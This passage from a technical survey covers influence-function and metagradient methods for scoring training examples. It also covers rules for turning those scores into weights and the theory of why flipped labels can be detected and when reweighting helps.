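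Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, argue for an even simpler score, the gradient alignment at the final model. They point out that heavy damping makes the inverse Hessian nearly proportional to the identity matrix, while light damping may leave it unstable. In a logistic regression test with 150 points, ten of them mislabelled, their score agreed almost perfectly with Koh and Liang's. On a curved dataset with a small neural network, the Hessian-based scores mixed mislabelled points with correct ones, while their dot-product score still separated them. They expect their score to fail on undertrained models, whose trusted gradient may not yet point in a useful direction.

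They also averaged the score over five versions of the final model, each made by randomly switching off some parameters. It is unclear how much this variation contributes, because they report the same accuracy and standard deviation at switch-off rates of 1%, 10% and 50% on each of the four datasets in that test.

Yang and colleagues found that single-model scores were better than TracIn's for choosing which examples to remove before retraining, on all five noisy image datasets they tried. They suggest that scores from different checkpoints can cancel each other out. This doesn't contradict Garima and colleagues' finding that more checkpoints bring the estimate closer to the full step-by-step sum, because a closer estimate isn't necessarily better for choosing which examples to remove.

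The speed advantage of dot products depends on what the timing includes. On CIFAR-10N, Yang and colleagues report 0.03 seconds for their dot-product score, 7.67 for LiSSA, 11.5 for DataInf and 22.54 for EK-FAC. These times exclude computing the gradients, which took another 65 seconds. If every method needs the same gradients, the totals are about 65 seconds for dot products and 88 for EK-FAC, so EK-FAC takes about a third longer rather than several hundred times as long.

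### SG-OIF: updating curvature during training

Hessian-based scores usually describe one finished model, so they go out of date if training continues. *SG-OIF* (Rao, Jiang and Xu, 2025) keeps the estimate of s current during training. It maintains a small set of reference examples, called anchors, and stores one vector s for each. After every training step, it updates each vector by adding ρ(g − Hs), where g is the anchor's current gradient, H is an easily computed approximation of the current curvature and ρ is a step size. The correction is zero when s solves Hs = g exactly.

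The remaining error, r = g − Hs, also determines the confidence c in the score. This confidence is 1 minus the ratio of r's length to a tolerance, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score of training example i for this anchor is −c s·∇ℓᵢ. An error half as large as the tolerance halves the score, and an error above the tolerance sets it to zero. When a score is large but its confidence is low, the method can use extra computation to improve s. It also replaces the anchors that have the lowest confidence from time to time.

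Confidence is a property of the anchor, not of the training example, so with a single anchor it multiplies every score by the same number and cannot change the ranking within a step. It matters when several anchors disagree, or when a weighting rule depends on the size of the scores. Rao and colleagues combine anchors inconsistently. Their formula takes a confidence-weighted average of scores already shrunk by confidence, while their algorithm adds the shrunken scores.

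A high confidence shows only that s solves the equation for the approximate curvature. The approximation may still be poor, or the anchor may be unrepresentative. The tolerance also rises with the learning rate and with an estimate of how uneven the curvature is. Rao and colleagues intend the method to suppress scores during unstable training, but it does so only if the errors grow faster than the tolerance.

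| Estimate | Score | Information used | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | −s·∇ℓᵢ, with s from repeated multiplication | One model and its curvature | Many rounds of multiplication |
| DataInf | Closed form made of dot products | One model and all training gradients | One correction from all gradients |
| Kronecker-factored | −s·∇ℓᵢ, with two small matrices per layer | One model, layer inputs and error signals | Decomposing the small matrices |
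| TracIn | Sum of ηₖ∇V·∇ℓᵢ | Several saved checkpoints | Gradients at every checkpoint |
| Final-model dot product | ∇V·∇ℓᵢ | One trained model | Gradients at one model |
| SG-OIF | −c s·∇ℓᵢ | Current model and running curvature | Updating s for every anchor |

### Metagradients over long stretches of training

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep the whole sum. They compute the metagradient, the derivative of the trained model's target loss with respect to every example weight, taken through the training steps. They start with all weights at 1, train the model, and update each weight by

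wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − ηmᵢ)

where mᵢ is the example's metagradient and η is a step size. They then train again with the new weights and repeat. The rule applies the limit at zero to the updated weight, not to the score. With η = 0.1, an example whose metagradient is 2 falls from 1 to 0.8, and it can recover if later metagradients are negative. The look-ahead algorithm would drop the same example from the batch at once.

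Computing a metagradient means working backwards through training, which requires the parameters at every step. Storing them all takes too much memory for a large model. Driss and colleagues use REPLAY, an existing algorithm that computes exact metagradients for moderately sized models and works with optimisers other than plain gradient descent.

Differentiating through a whole training run for each update of the example weights would be very slow, so the method splits the run into K equal segments. At the end of each segment, it measures the target loss, differentiates back to the start of the segment and updates the example weights. Training then continues from the current parameters. After K segments, the model returns to its starting point but the example weights carry over. With runs of 2,000 steps, ten updates take 20,000 training steps without segments and 2,000 with K = 10.

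The drawback is that each metagradient covers only the effect up to the end of its segment. An example that does not appear in a segment has no effect there and gets a metagradient of zero. Driss and colleagues use K = 1, 10 or 20. If K equals the number of training steps, the method becomes a variant of the one-step algorithm, and they report clearly worse results when K is close to that number.

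Learning a separate weight for each example becomes unwieldy for large datasets and leaves new examples without a weight. An alternative is to predict the weight from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. The predicted weight for example i is log(1 + exp(ψ·φᵢ + ψ₀)), which is always positive. Here φᵢ is the example's embedding, and ψ and ψ₀ are learned. The chain rule turns the metagradients for individual weights into an update for ψ and ψ₀, so every example in a segment contributes to the same rule.

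Driss and colleagues apply this to reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a language model's answers. The embedding of a prompt and two answers has 4,608 numbers, so the rule has 4,609 parameters, whereas a separate weight for each example would require 45,000. The rule can lower the weight of a recognisable kind of bad data, such as spam. It is less suited to random label flips, because an example's content doesn't show whether its label has been changed. A rule that used an embedding of the input alone would give the same weight to a cat photograph labelled "cat" and an identical one labelled "dog".

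Once learned, the weights can be reused in a larger run without computing metagradients for it. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and kept them fixed while training models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Loss was lower than with uniform weighting at every size. They also applied a rule learned on 45,000 human preferences to a set of about 155,000. Both uses assume that an example which hurts a small model will also hurt a large one.

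### Short-horizon bias

Judging a choice by its effect a few steps later can favour choices that are bad over a full training run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) called this problem short-horizon bias and studied it for learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Ren also led the work on the one-step weighting algorithm.

The first experiment used a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions with noisy gradients. A greedy schedule chose the learning rate and momentum at each step to minimise the loss after that step. Its final loss was 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimised over all 250 steps. The greedy schedule lowered the learning rate quickly, which reduced random movement in steep directions and immediately lowered the loss. But the smaller steps then made almost no progress in flat directions. This bias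 towards immediate gains needs both noise and uneven curvature, since the greedy schedule was optimal when either was absent.

The same pattern appeared in neural networks, where even 100 steps of look-ahead can be too few. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues optimised learning-rate schedules for horizons of 100 to 20,000 steps and then trained for 20,000 steps with each. The 100-step schedule gave a final training loss more than a thousand times as high as the 20,000-step schedule did, although the differences in classification error were smaller.

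Wu and colleagues did not test example weights, and the one-step algorithm rescales its weights, so it cannot simply shrink every update. The argument about steep and flat directions still applies to how it chooses between examples. Suppose the training and trusted losses are both 50x² + 0.5y², and the model is at x = 0.1, y = 1. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss, but the gradient is (10, 1) because the loss is much steeper along x. The table compares three training examples.

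| Example | Gradient | One-step alignment | Alignment after dividing by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.2, −1) | 1 | −0.98 |

The one-step score ranks A far above B. Over a long run the order reverses, because later training soon corrects x with or without A, while progress in y is slow and lasts. The one-step score also gives C the same value as B, although C moves y in the wrong direction. A mislabelled example can therefore get a positive weight if it helps in a steep direction while doing lasting damage in a flat one.

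Driss and colleagues report poor results with very short segments, which fits this explanation, but they used preference data rather than deliberately flipped labels, and short segments also make each metagradient noisier. Longer segments reduce the bias but require more computation per update. Hessian-based scores correct for curvature too, but they are derived for a model that stays near a minimum.

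### Rules for turning scores into weights

A good score can still produce poor weights. In this part, a positive score s means the example is helpful, as with gradient alignment.

Clipping, the rule in the one-step algorithm, sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum. Negative weights seem to be dangerous in other settings too. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, choose weights for language-model fine-tuning so that the combined gradient of a batch matches the gradient of a target dataset. When they allowed negative weights, training diverged immediately.

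An exponential rule gives each example a weight proportional to exp(βs), where s is its score. Setting β to zero restores uniform weighting, and a large β concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, use this rule with β = 0.05 for models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest route. Their scores measure an example's effect on the resulting decisions instead of on the trusted loss. They refit the model five times and add up the scores. An example that scores −2 in every round ends with exp(−0.5), or 61%, of the weight of one that always scores zero.

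A sigmoid rule gives an example with score s the weight 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which increases with s and equals 0.5 when s is zero. Before any rescaling, the weight lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the other examples' scores.

Outright removal sets the weight of the lowest-scoring examples to zero and leaves the others equal. Yang and colleagues remove the lowest-scoring 5% and retrain. Even if the scores ranked every mislabelled example lowest, this would remove just over half of them in the version of CIFAR-10N with 9% wrong labels, and only one in eight in the version with 40%.

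The table shows three of these rules applied to the same scores, with β = 1 and the weights rescaled to sum to one. Suppose C is correctly labelled but unusual, and D is mislabelled.

| Example | Score | Clipping | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.420 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.164 | 0.297 |
| C | −0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.226 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.057 |

Clipping removes D, but it also removes C. The exponential rule gives C some weight and D almost none. The sigmoid rule stays closest to uniform weighting and leaves D with nearly a quarter of its uniform weight of 0.25. Removing the example with the lowest score would drop D and give the other three a weight of one third each.

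### What noisy scores do to the weights

Scores are noisy because they come from small batches and approximate formulas. Suppose an error raises A's score from 2 to 5. Its weight becomes 0.91 with clipping, 0.98 with the exponential rule and 0.45 with the sigmoid. The exponential rule is the most sensitive to a single overestimate, while the sigmoid limits its effect. Removal depends only on the ranking, so this error does not affect it.

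None of the rules can correct a score with the wrong sign. If an error of 3 raises D's score from −2 to 1, all three rules in the table give D a weight between 0.21 and 0.29, about the same as uniform weighting would. Removal would then drop C and keep D, the mislabelled example, for the whole retraining run. Methods that recompute their scores at every step may correct the mistake in the next batch.

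Clipping also turns random errors into an upward bias. Suppose the true score is −0.1 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The clipped score is then either 0.9 or zero, and averages 0.45. An example with a true score of 0.5 averages 0.75 under the same noise. So before rescaling, the harmful example gets on average more than half as much weight as the clearly helpful one.

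The rules also behave differently once the model fits the trusted set and the scores shrink. Clipping scales the scores back up, along with their errors. If all four scores in the table fall to a hundredth of their size, the exponential and sigmoid rules move to within 0.006 of uniform weighting. This protects them from noise, but it also gives mislabelled examples nearly uniform weight again late in training, when memorisation does the most harm. Dividing the scores by their typical size in the batch avoids this, but it amplifies noise as clipping does.

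Averaging scores before applying a rule helps with all of these problems. The average of 25 independent estimates has a fifth of the noise of a single estimate. Metagradient descent averages implicitly, because each update changes a weight only a little. Driss and colleagues also mention an optimiser that uses only the sign of each derivative, which stops one extreme value from causing a large change.

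Unlike averaging, scoring examples jointly addresses overlap. In *TUE-Detector*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) weight training examples for a detector of AI-generated videos. They find the scores for a whole batch at once by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, so near-copies share the credit instead of each receiving all of it. They turn the scores into weights and recompute them every few epochs. But joint fitting can be sensitive to noise too. Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues found that choosing examples and fitting their weights at the same time made the selection unstable, so they choose the examples first, with equal weights, and fit the weights afterwards.

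### A small network that learns the rule

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) learns the weighting rule by training a second, very small network alongside the classifier. This network's only input is an example's current training loss, and its output is the example's weight. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and a sigmoid output, so the weight lies between 0 and 1.

Each training step resembles the one-step algorithm, but the look-ahead step uses the current weights, and the method updates the small network to reduce the trusted loss. The classifier then makes its real update with the new weights. The small network's parameters Θ change in proportion to

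Σⱼ (gradient alignment of example j) × (derivative of the weight of j with respect to Θ)

The update tends to raise the weight for an example's loss value if the example's alignment is positive and lower it if the alignment is negative. It also changes the weights of examples with similar losses, so the rule effectively averages many noisy alignments. Shu and colleagues found that the weights changed more steadily during training than those of the one-step algorithm. The trusted loss is still computed after a single look-ahead step, so short-horizon bias can also affect the learned rule.

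The trusted set lets the rule adapt to the problem. With 40% uniform label noise, the learned weight fell as the loss rose. With very unequal class sizes and no label noise, the learned weight rose with the loss, giving more weight to rare classes. Anyone fixing the rule in advance would have to choose one of these directions.

However, two examples with the same loss always get the same weight. Suppose 100 examples have a loss near 4. Of these, 90 are mislabelled and have an alignment of −1, while ten are rare but correctly labelled and have an alignment of 1. The alignments sum to −80, so the small network lowers the weight of all 100 examples. Clipping the individual alignments would keep the ten correct examples, provided the scores were accurate enough to distinguish them from the mislabelled ones.

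## Theory: why a wrong label shows up, and what weights can guarantee

All these scores and rules depend on a wrong label changing an example's gradient in a recognisable way. For logistic regression, we can write this change exactly.

### The gradient of a flipped label

The calculation with four examples used the gradient (p − y)x. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), with z = θ·x. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − 1 for label 1 and p for label 0, which is p − y in both cases. The derivative of z with respect to θ is x, so by the chain rule the gradient is (p − y)x.

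Suppose x belongs to class 1 and the model gives that class a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the gradient is −0.1x. With the label flipped to 0, it is 0.9x, which is nine times as long and points the opposite way. If the model gives the true class a probability q, the flipped label's gradient is q/(1 − q) times as long as the correct label's, so a flipped label stands out more as the model improves.

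Both changes also appear in validation influence. Take a trusted example from the same class, to which the model gives a probability of 0.8, and let the dot product of the two inputs be 1. The gradient alignment is (−0.1)(−0.2) = 0.02 with the correct label and (0.9)(−0.2) = −0.18 with the flipped one. For logistic regression, the Hessian H is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training examples and contains no labels, so at fixed parameters, flipping the label also multiplies the influence by −9 when the Hessian is included.

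The sign also depends on the inputs. If a training input resembles trusted inputs from the other class more than those from its own, the correct label gets a negative alignment and the wrong label a positive one. So the signal relies on inputs of the same class being more alike than inputs of different classes, at least in the features the model uses.

Self-influence is −(p − y)² xᵀH⁻¹x. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, flipping that label raises (p − y)² from 0.01 to 0.81, which makes self-influence 81 times as large without changing its sign. A rare but correctly labelled example has the same factor of 0.81 if the model gives its label a probability of only 0.1.

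### More than two classes

In a network with many classes, the last layer's error signal is p − y, a vector with one entry per class. The alignment in that layer is again the similarity between the layer inputs multiplied by the similarity between the error signals. The table gives the error-signal similarity for a photograph of a cat. There are ten classes, and the model gives each input's true class a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine.

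| Trusted example | Cat labelled "cat" | Cat labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.011 | −0.100 |
| Dog | −0.001 | 0.110 |
| Any other class | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Trusted cats contribute negatively to the mislabelled photograph's score, and trusted dogs contribute positively. The total is negative only because the photograph's layer inputs are more similar to those of cats. If the similarity to dogs is half the similarity to cats, the two contributions add up to −0.100 + 0.055 = −0.045. If it is nine tenths, they almost cancel. A label flipped to a similar class is therefore harder to detect than one flipped to a random class, even when the model classifies the photograph correctly.

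Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, derive the entries for correctly labelled pairs and show that they shrink with the square of the model's remaining uncertainty. For pairs from different classes, the product becomes so small that a slight change in the model's scores can reverse its sign. On two-class film reviews, they found that the gradient products of correctly labelled pairs were almost always positive within a class, but clustered tightly around zero across classes and were about equally likely to be positive or negative.

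Nguyen and colleagues therefore score each training example separately against the trusted examples of each class and keep the lowest score. For the mislabelled cat, the lowest score is the −0.100, so the agreement with dogs has no effect. The method requires the class of each trusted example, but not the true class of the training example.

### Why timing matters

A wrong label produces a large gradient only while the model gives it a low probability. Once the model has memorised the label and gives it a probability of 0.98, the gradient shrinks from 0.9x to 0.02x. The table tracks a correct and a flipped label through training. It assumes that inputs of the same class have a dot product of 1, and that the model fits the trusted example and the correctly labelled training example equally well.

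| Stage | Gradient size, correct label | Gradient size, flipped label | Alignment, correct label | Alignment, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Early learning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| After memorisation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | −0.0004 |

Self-influence and the training loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one at the start or after memorisation, because both labels give gradients of the same length. Gradient alignment has the right sign throughout, but by the end it is close to zero. If the trusted examples are outside the training set, the model may misclassify some of them after memorisation, so their gradients stay larger, but the mislabelled example's own gradient is still short.

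Liu and colleagues also prove that, for their linear classifier, the early phase lasts for a number of steps at least proportional to 1/α, where α is the learning rate. During this phase, the training gradient stays well correlated with the direction that separates the true classes.

When a mislabelled example's gradient vanishes, the example stops changing the model, but the model's output has already shifted to fit the wrong label, and that shift remains. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, hypothesise from the fading gradient that memorised examples end up with a negligible effect on the class boundary if only 5–10% of the labels are wrong, but the fading gradient doesn't establish this. Scores computed from a finished model can miss the earlier shift, which is a reason to compute them during training or from earlier checkpoints.

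### Random flips shorten the average gradient

The early signal also explains why ordinary training can do well for a while. Consider two classes, all parameters at zero and a flip rate of r. Every p is then 0.5, so an example from class 1 has the gradient −0.5x if its label is correct and 0.5x if it is flipped. The expected gradient is

(1 − r)(−0.5x) + r(0.5x) = −(1 − 2r) 0.5x

The same factor appears for class 0, so the expected gradient of the whole dataset is (1 − 2r) times the clean gradient. At a flip rate of 40%, it points in the same direction as the clean gradient but is a fifth as long. It is zero at 50% and points in the opposite direction above that.

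With C classes and labels flipped uniformly to the incorrect ones at rate r, the same calculation gives the factor 1 − rC/(C − 1). For ten classes, the factor is 0.56 at a flip rate of 40%, still 0.11 at 80%, and zero at 90%. This fits the results of Baygorrea and Gomes, whose network briefly classified most test digits correctly with 80% of the training labels wrong.

Sampling noise also obscures the shorter gradient more easily. In a batch of 100 examples with 40% of the labels flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. In a dataset of 50,000, the surplus is 10,000 on average and the standard deviation is about 220. The gradient from a single small batch may therefore point in a poor direction, but the combined gradient from many batches rarely does.

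Later in training, the expected gradient for a class 1 input is (p − (1 − r))x, which is zero when p = 1 − r. At a flip rate of r = 0.4, averaging over many similar inputs therefore pulls the model towards a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. The model becomes less confident but still predicts the same class. The prediction changes when the model fits individual labels instead of averaging over them.

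Under random flips, removing the wrong labels early in training mostly makes progress faster and less noisy, without changing the expected direction of the updates. Random weights that ignore the labels, which experimenters use as a baseline, don't change that direction either. The larger benefit should come later, if the weights keep the model from memorising wrong labels.

### Systematic flips turn it

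Now suppose labels flip only in class 1. Let every class 1 example have the input (1, 1) and every class 0 example the input (1, −1). The first number is a constant that allows the model to have an overall bias toward one class. If the classes are the same size and all parameters are zero, the average gradients are as follows.

| Labels | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| All correct | (0, −0.5) |
| 40% of both classes flipped | (0, −0.1) |
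| 40% of class 1 flipped to class 0 | (0.2, −0.3) |

With one-sided flips, only 20% of all labels are wrong, so more of the useful second component remains. But the flips add a first component that pushes every prediction towards class 0, and more data will not remove it.

This bias can persist even if the model memorises nothing. Suppose an ambiguous input belongs to class 1 with probability P. If a fraction r of class 1 labels are flipped to class 0, and none are flipped the other way, the input is labelled 1 with probability (1 − r)P. At r = 0.4, this exceeds one half only if P is above 0.83. A model that learns the noisy label probabilities exactly will therefore predict class 0 for every input with P between 0.5 and 0.83, even though class 1 is more likely. When both classes flip at the same rate, the threshold stays at 0.5.

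Theory therefore predicts that good weights help more against systematic flips than against random ones, because systematic flips make uniform weighting go wrong from the start. But when the flips are between similar classes, good weights are also hardest to estimate, because the alignment signal is weakest there, as the cat and dog example showed.

### What the one-step algorithm guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that their algorithm never increases the trusted loss V if the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes that no training gradient is longer than some constant σ and that V is smooth, meaning that its gradient differs between any two points by at most L times the distance between them.

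With a batch of n examples, the update moves the parameters by −(α/n) Σ max(aᵢ, 0)∇ℓᵢ, where aᵢ = ∇V·∇ℓᵢ is the alignment of example i. To first order, V changes by −(α/n) Σ max(aᵢ, 0)², which can't be positive because every harmful example has zero weight. Curvature can increase V by at most an amount proportional to α², so a small enough α keeps the total change at or below zero.

The published condition on the learning rate, α ≤ 2n/(Lσ²), appears too loose. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of n vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false for two identical nonzero vectors. Restoring the missing factor of n gives α ≤ 2/(Lσ²), and the rest of the proof then holds.

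Progress also cannot stop while ∇V is nonzero, because the trusted examples belong to the training set. Their alignments average to |∇V|², so at least one of them is positive, and some batch will eventually contain that example. Ren and colleagues derive a convergence rate from this. After T steps, the smallest expected value of |∇V|² so far is at most C/√T for some constant C, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

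The proof assumes plain gradient descent, weights without rescaling, and the entire trusted set at every step. With rescaling, the update no longer shrinks as the alignments shrink, so a fixed learning rate can overshoot and raise the trusted loss.

A falling trusted loss is also a weak guarantee. Gradient descent on the trusted examples alone would also lower that loss, even if the resulting model performed badly on new data. The theorem doesn't compare the learned weights with uniform weights or show that mislabelled examples get low weights. Driss and colleagues saw trusted and test loss diverge when they used a trusted set of 3,000 human preferences to learn weights for about 155,000 others. The first few weight updates improved the test loss, but further updates overfitted the trusted set.

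### Theorems on choosing a clean subset

Driss and colleagues prove stronger results for a simpler problem, linear regression with numerical labels. The correct label depends on only one feature. On average, half the training examples have the correct label, and the other labels are off by an error of size δ with the same sign as a second, irrelevant feature. Each input also has many weak nuisance features, which let the model fit every training example exactly.

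The theorems assume an ideal selector instead of learned weights. It fits a model to every subset of a fixed size smaller than half the data, and keeps the model with the lowest loss on the trusted set. The alternative is to train on all the data, or on a random subset, and then fine-tune on the trusted examples.

The first theorem holds even when the label errors are small. As the training set grows, the selector's expected error tends to zero, while the alternative's stays above a positive constant times δ². Ordinary regression gives the irrelevant feature a coefficient of about 0.4δ no matter how much data it has, and fine-tuning on a few trusted examples does not fully remove that coefficient. This is the regression counterpart of a systematic label flip.

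The selector needs only four trusted examples. With very many nuisance features, only two coefficients still affect the predictions, so a few trusted examples are enough to compare models. Driss and colleagues show that the selected model's expected error is then at most twelve times that of a model trained on a clean subset of the same size. The clean-subset model's expected error tends to zero, so the selected model's does too.

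The second theorem covers severe corruption. With the number of examples fixed and δ growing without limit, any subset that contains a corrupted example eventually has a huge trusted loss, so the selector rejects it whenever a clean subset exists. If the selector keeps a share s of n examples, the probability that it keeps only clean ones tends to at least 1 − exp(−2n(½ − s)²). For s = 0.4, this lower bound is 86% with 100 examples and almost 100% with 1,000.

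No one could run this selector on real data, because choosing even 40 of 100 examples means comparing about 10²⁸ models. The practical method follows metagradients instead, and Driss and colleagues do not claim that it finds the best subset. The second theorem also transfers poorly to classification, because a class label cannot be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

In a third theorem, every label is correct but the trusted inputs and the training inputs have different distributions. The selector still beats the alternative because it chooses examples that emphasise what matters for the trusted data. Even an ideal method can therefore give zero weight to a correctly labelled example.

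### When a network fits every example

The most serious theoretical objection to example weights applies to networks large enough to fit all their training data. Once the loss on an example is zero, its gradient is zero too, so multiplying the gradient by a weight changes nothing.

Suppose a linear model with squared error has training inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, so that fitting one example doesn't affect the others. Each step multiplies an example's remaining error by 1 − αw, where α is the learning rate and w is the example's weight. With α = 0.1 and w = 1, 0.5% of the error is left after 50 steps. With w = 0.1, 61% is left after 50 steps, but only 0.7% after 500. The lower weight makes memorisation take about ten times as long but doesn't prevent it.

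*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a broad class of methods, including those that change the weights during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is training with uniform weights.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, such updates can reach only one set of parameters that fits every label. Any weights that bring the training loss to zero therefore lead to the same model.

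They confirmed this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where uniform weights and two reweighting methods converged to the same parameters. For very wide networks trained with squared error, they prove that reweighted and uniformly weighted training give nearly identical outputs on any test input. The proof assumes a small learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values.

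Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a classifier's parameters keep growing and only their direction settles. The loss of a well-fitted example is about exp(−m), where m is its margin, the amount by which its score clears the class boundary. Multiplying this loss by 0.01 has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the margin, which matters less as margins grow. A linear classifier therefore converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the labelled classes, whatever positive weights the examples have.

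Training approaches this limit very slowly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) bounds the distance from the widest-margin direction by a constant divided by log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The weights affect the constant, so they can matter throughout a realistic training run. The paper also shows that the weights have a permanent effect on any part of the data that a linear model cannot separate.

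Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, saw the effect of weights fade in real networks. They trained image classifiers to separate cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of uniform weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine training runs, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

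The result also held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same conclusion in a smaller repeat of the experiments. However, Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and did not test giving the flipped examples lower weights than the correct ones.

### Zeros, early stopping and regularisation

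A weight of zero avoids the problem because the label then no longer contributes to the training loss. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed the final predictions, and that reweighting the remaining examples did not undo the change. Clipping and removal can set a weight to zero, but the exponential and sigmoid rules always leave a mislabelled example with a small positive weight.

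The weights also have to stay at zero. Zhai and colleagues' result for linear regression still applies when weights are zero at some steps, as long as the training loss on all examples reaches zero. If noise in the one-step algorithm gives a mislabelled example a positive weight in one batch out of ten, the model can still memorise it, though more slowly.

Another answer is to stop training before the weights lose their effect, as many practical runs already do. Byrd and Lipton note that fine-tuning the language model BERT usually takes three or four epochs, while the effect of extreme weights in their tests took more than 100 epochs to settle. Driss and colleagues train their reward models for a single epoch at a time. But early stopping also protects uniform weighting from memorisation, so a fair test should compare weighted training with uniform training stopped at its own best epoch.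 Zhai and colleagues report that in earlier studies of real tasks with shifted data, reweighting did not significantly improve results even with early stopping.

Regularisation can preserve the effect of weights by penalising large parameters. In the example with inputs at right angles, training from zero with a penalty of μ/2 times the squared length of θ brings the model's output for an example with label y and weight w to wy/(w + μ). With μ = 0.1, the model fits 91% of the label at a weight of 1, 50% at a weight of 0.1 and 9% at a weight of 0.01. With μ = 0.001, it fits 99% even at a weight of 0.1. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much the weights matter. Byrd and Lipton consider this a drawback because nobody knows how to choose the penalty for this purpose. In their experiments, such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales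 a network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

Zhai and colleagues prove that a weak regularisation penalty is not enough for example weights to change a model much. If a wide network trained with squared error and a penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised, uniformly weighted training by at most an amount proportional to √ε. Weights can make a large difference only if the model fits its training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues regard the worse fit as a drawback, since the labels in their setting are correct. With label noise, a worse fit is partly the aim, because a model that ignores the wrong labels should have a high loss on them.

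A different loss function can also keep the weights relevant. Zhai and colleagues describe one that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. Multiplying 1/m by 0.01 has the same effect as making the margin 100 times as large, however far the margins grow. The existing proof covers linear classifiers.

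## Experiments on finding flipped labels

In theory, a wrong label should give an example a score that marks it as harmful, at least until the model memorises the example. To test this, researchers flip some labels in a clean dataset, train a model on it and rank the training examples from most to least harmful. They know which labels they flipped, so they can count how many of those examples rank near the top.

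### Measuring a ranking

Recall at an inspection budget is the share of all wrong labels that a person would find by checking a fixed number of examples from the top of the ranking. Precision in the top 1% is the share of examples in that top 1% that have wrong labels. If 10,000 of 50,000 training labels are wrong, the top 1% contains 500 examples, and even if all 500 are mislabelled, they make up only 5% of the errors.

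Two other metrics use the whole ranking. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random correctly labelled one, so a random order scores 50%. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the mislabelled examples, and for a random order it is about equal to the share of wrong labels.

The table compares two invented rankings of the 50,000 examples. In ranking A, 95% of the first 500 examples are mislabelled and the remaining 49,500 are in random order. In ranking B, 80% of the first 10,000 are mislabelled, with no useful order within that group or after it.

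| Metric | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 1% | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong labels found in the first 10,000 | 23% | 80% |
| AUC | 52% | 87.5% |

Ranking A has better top-1% precision than ranking B but misses far more of the wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues avoid this problem by flagging exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels and reporting the share of wrong labels missed. By that measure, A misses 77% and B misses 20%.

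AUC has a different weakness in that it does not depend on how common wrong labels are. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of wrong labels and also flags 5% of correct ones. If 20% of all labels are wrong, 82% of the flagged examples are mislabelled. If only 1% are wrong, that figure falls to 15%, although the AUC is the same.

### Spam and handwritten digits

Koh and Liang ran an early version of this test in 2017. They flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression on word counts to recognise spam. They simulated a person who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected any flipped labels. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this worked better than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking them in random order.

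In this model, the magnitude of self-influence is (p − y)² multiplied by xᵀH⁻¹x. The first factor alone would rank emails in the same order as the loss, while the second is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words. An unusual email pulls the model towards its own label, right or wrong, which lowers its loss. The second factor partly compensates for this, which may be why self-influence did better than loss.

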